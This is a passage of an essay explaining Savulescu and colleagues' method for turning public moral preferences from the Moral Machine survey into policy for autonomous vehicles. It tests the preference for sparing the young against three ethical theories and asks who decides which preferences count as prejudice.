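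Savulescu and colleagues want to use public preferences without simply obeying them. Their method adapts an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought people could justify their moral views by adjusting judgments about particular cases and general principles until the two fit together. Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, is usually something that one person does with their own judgments. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public, and a group of policymakers, specialists and citizens tests them against several theories. It has five steps:

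1. Researchers collect public preferences and screen them. They look for answers that depend on mood, wording or the order of questions, check that voters understood the task and had time to think, and make sure that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they compare what people say with what people do.
2. The group collects the ethical theories, principles and official guidelines that bear on the question.
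3. It checks which of these support each preference. A preference gains justification when theories that disagree about much else all support it.
4. It rejects preferences that most reasonable theories condemn, however popular they are. A popular preference with broad theoretical support has a strong claim to become policy. For one that divides the theories, there is no fixed recipe, but the group can clarify or narrow it, and can give more weight to theories that reflect the public's views.
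5. Policymakers turn the result into a proposal for the ordinary democratic process.

Citizens' juries or assemblies can deliberate before the policymakers do. Such a group looks for a policy that people with different moral theories could each justify, rather than trying to discover which theory is true, as an individual following Rawls might.

For the preference for sparing the young, the method starts with the quality of the data. Savulescu and colleagues are fairly confident in the Moral Machine's results because the sample was huge and no demographic group reversed any preference. They also say that people who read written descriptions answered no differently from people who relied on pictures, but people who opened the descriptions actually had stronger preferences. That difference doesn't threaten the result, but Bigman and Gray's finding that the preference is much weaker when people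 can choose equal treatment might. If a preference must survive changes in how researchers present the question, this one may not pass.

If it does pass, the next task is to compare it with the theories. Savulescu and colleagues consider three:

- A Kantian, on their reading, rejects the preference because it trades one person's rights against another's.
- A utilitarian accepts it, because a younger person usually has more life, and so more well-being, still to come.
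- A contractualist asks what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the younger or the older person. Most would probably give priority to the young, who have had less life and have more to lose.

In an earlier study, participants were asked which of two infants to save when there was not enough care for both. They favoured the infant who would live longer if the difference was large, but usually chose to toss a coin if it was small, such as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that the same might apply to age. A car might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

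In this way, the method narrows the public's apparent wish to spare the young into a rule that counts only large age differences. The narrower rule is also easier for a machine to apply, because a camera can distinguish a child from an 80-year-old more reliably than a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old. Savulescu and colleagues don't present the rule as final and want more deliberation and research. German law would forbid even this version. By contrast, all three theories reject the public's preference for saving women over men, so the method discards it however large the majority.

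A result supported by two theories out of three is not strong, because it depends on which theories are included. Adding a strict egalitarian theory that always requires a coin toss would split them two against two. Kuilman and colleagues' imaginary parliament of principles had the same weakness. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, which keeps out arbitrary additions but gives philosophers a good deal of influence over the outcome.

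### Who does the screening?

Some of the screening is technical and requires no view about which answers are right. For instance, anyone can test whether people's answers are stable by shuffling the order of the questions, and sceptics can repeat the test.

Comparing what people say with what they do requires judgment. Savulescu and colleagues say that survey answers that clearly conflict with behaviour are a poor basis for policy. They cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do so. The two groups may differ, since women who would never end a pregnancy have less reason to take the test. The advice is also hard to reconcile with their view that, for cars, the law should follow people's moral judgment rather than what they say they would buy.

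Deciding what counts as prejudice is a moral judgment. Savulescu and colleagues give disability as an example. In the study of infants, participants always favoured the child without a disability, even when the other child's disability was mild. Someone who believes that disability is a disadvantage only because society treats disabled people badly will see this preference as prejudice and remove it. Someone who believes that certain disabilities make life worse will keep it and weigh it against the theories. The researchers mention both views, and whoever runs the first step chooses between them before the main deliberation begins.

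The same could happen with age. A screener who regards the preference for the young as prejudice against the old could delete it as unreliable data, so policymakers would never discuss it. It would be better to limit the first step to tests that others can repeat, and to leave accusations of prejudice for the open discussion, where someone has to defend them. Disabled and older people should take part in that discussion, because they are most likely to notice when a screener has mistaken a common prejudice for a considered judgment.
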